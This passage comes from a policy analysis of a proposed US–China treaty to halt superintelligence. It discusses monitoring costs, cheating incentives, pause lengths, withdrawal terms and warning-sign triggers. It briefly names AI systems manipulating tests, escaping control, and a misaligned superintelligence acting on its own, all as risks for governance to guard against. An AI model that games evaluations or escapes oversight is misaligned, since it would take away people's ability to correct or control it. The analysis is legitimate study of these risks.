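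| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Leader's lead over a cheating follower stays at six months, but both have equal computing power | Never |
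| Equal countries, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

These dates are illustrative. Gan states that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also invented. The model leaves out false alarms, renegotiation and the military secrets that inspectors might learn. It treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, even though the leader in Gan's simulation still reaches the final level of AI first.

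Changing the risks can also make the period when cooperation works start later and end sooner. In a version with the much larger risks from Gan's simulations, a race is at first so dangerous that a deceived country would rather wait than restart, so it cannot credibly threaten to restart if the other country cheats. Cooperation works only from about month 6, once safety research has made a race more survivable, to about month 10.

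Deterrence in this model is also a weak form of safety. At the start of the pause, the cheapest sufficient monitoring would catch only 32 per cent of cheats in time. That is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To reduce that to 10 per cent, the countries would have to spend about three and a half times the most they are willing to pay. Anyone who expects a single unaligned superintelligence to kill everybody would not accept those odds.

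The mechanism is more believable than the dates, because a fixed gap gives less protection when both sides can cross it faster. But it depends on computing power continuing to grow, which Gan assumes and a treaty could control. The MIRI draft would let its governing council cap the yearly production of AI chips. A strict cap would slow the loss of protection or nearly stop it. It would also leave countries with fewer chips for harmless uses, which might make some less willing to join.

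This result makes early work on verification look more urgent. In the example, halving the cost of monitoring adds about 13 months, but secure devices may take three to seven years to develop and install. If governments began that work only when they signed, the agreement could fail before the devices made it affordable.

### How long the halt should last

The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk a good deal but might not be enough to solve alignment. A country can leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, but must first give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips.

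Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends limiting frontier AI for a fixed period. A new organisation, set up when the period begins, would spend it working out the conditions for relaxing the limits afterwards. This could shorten the negotiations, because governments would not have to agree in advance on what counts as safe AI. If they tried to write conditions for ending the treaty, they would have little to copy, because none of the treaties Finke surveyed sets out specific ones. However, companies could spend the period preparing to race on the day it ends.

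Finke would let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. He chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and he wanted members to be able to respond if an outsider suddenly began to build one. A short notice period probably makes it easier for a nervous government to join. An open withdrawal is also less dangerous than secret cheating, since the other members can resume development as soon as they hear of it, though that would end the halt.

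"AI 2040: Plan A", a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, has a more detailed schedule. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres during the pause. A deal in 2029 would come somewhat sooner than Guest's central estimate if that estimate is counted from September 2026. The six years between the deal and the pause would probably be enough to develop secure verification, but AI would become far more capable in that time than the MIRI draft would allow.

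The pause in Plan A lasts 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation remains worthwhile in Gan's main example. The pause would need much cheaper monitoring, limits on chip production or some other help to last that long.

### Ways to shorten the path

David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argues that governments can start negotiating before anyone knows the technical details. If they share a clear goal, they can settle the rules during the talks and update them later. He cites as a warning the pandemic treaty proposed in 2021, which he thinks ended with almost no real commitments because countries never agreed on its purpose. A halt to superintelligence has a clearer purpose.

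Agreeing on a goal may leave most of the work undone, as it did in the atomic talks of the 1940s. Governments could easily agree in principle to halt superintelligence and then spend years on details such as who may inspect military data centres and what happens to a country that refuses. Starting early still helps, because experts can work on verification in the meantime, as long as leaders don't treat a declaration as a substitute for limits.

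Another approach is to agree in advance on when to slow down. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former chair of a risk group at the international body against money laundering, proposes that the two countries choose warning signs and decide what each will do when they appear. The signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone, more skilful attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. The countries would then slow or stop specified kinds of development before a model became catastrophically dangerous.

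This would let the two countries finish the slow part, the negotiation, before either has to give anything up. It may also be easier to accept than the speed limits near the top of Amodei's ladder of agreements. But the two countries would have to agree that a warning sign had appeared, and the country in the lead would have the strongest reason to deny it. METR's range for the acceleration at Anthropic was so wide that, if the trigger were a doubling, each government could cite a credible calculation to support its position. A trigger based on something inspectors can count, such as chips or operations, would cause fewer disputes but would be a weaker measure of the danger. And if AI becomes lethal as suddenly as Yudkowsky expects, there may be no useful warning signs.

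Guest pointed out that the agreement need not be a formal treaty, and thought it at least 40 per cent likely that such an agreement would begin less formally. An American president can conclude an executive agreement without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires, which could save months or years. But the next president could abandon it more easily, and Congress would still have to pass much of the necessary domestic law. Congress passed the law for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, the year after the convention entered into force. An executive agreement would therefore work best for things the government controls directly, such as hotlines and information exchange, or as a stopgap while Congress debates the rest.

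The draft saves time by starting with two countries. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being ready by a given date, there is an 81 per cent chance that both will be, and each additional essential member would lower that chance. However, Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and one Dutch company makes machines essential to producing them. Allies could also resent a council on which only Washington and Beijing have a vote. Guest gave a 50 per cent chance that the most practical arrangement was for the United States to reach an informal understanding with its allies and then negotiate with China, and a 30 per cent chance that it was purely bilateral talks. Talks with allies add a step, but they may prevent a longer delay after Washington and Beijing have signed.

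### What a late or partial treaty would still achieve

If the two countries agreed on the training limit but not on a research ban, better algorithms would keep weakening the limit. If the operations needed for a given ability continued to fall to a third each year, developers who stayed within 10²⁴ operations could, after about four years, match a run a hundred times larger that used today's algorithms. That would be a substantial delay, though far short of the decades the draft might need. The delay could be shorter if AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, or longer if researchers struggle to develop them without large experiments.

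A halt that collapses early could also save lives. In Gan's simulations, the risk of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 27 per cent if they first pause for a year, and 7 per cent if they pause for two. These figures assume that a year of ordinary safety research removes almost two thirds of the danger at every later level of capability, which Yudkowsky would dispute. They also assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the final level. If the other country carries on, the risk is 79 per cent after a two-year pause, compared with 99 per cent for a race. The value of a temporary treaty therefore depends heavily on what the countries do when it ends.

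A treaty that came after someone had built a dangerous AI could still help if that AI had not yet escaped control. Governments could forbid stronger models, count the chips able to run the dangerous one, and switch off those they could not inspect. They would have to act faster and more intrusively than under the 2025 draft, and they could not recall weights that a company had already published. If a superintelligence with the wrong goals were already acting on its own, a treaty would be too late to stop it.
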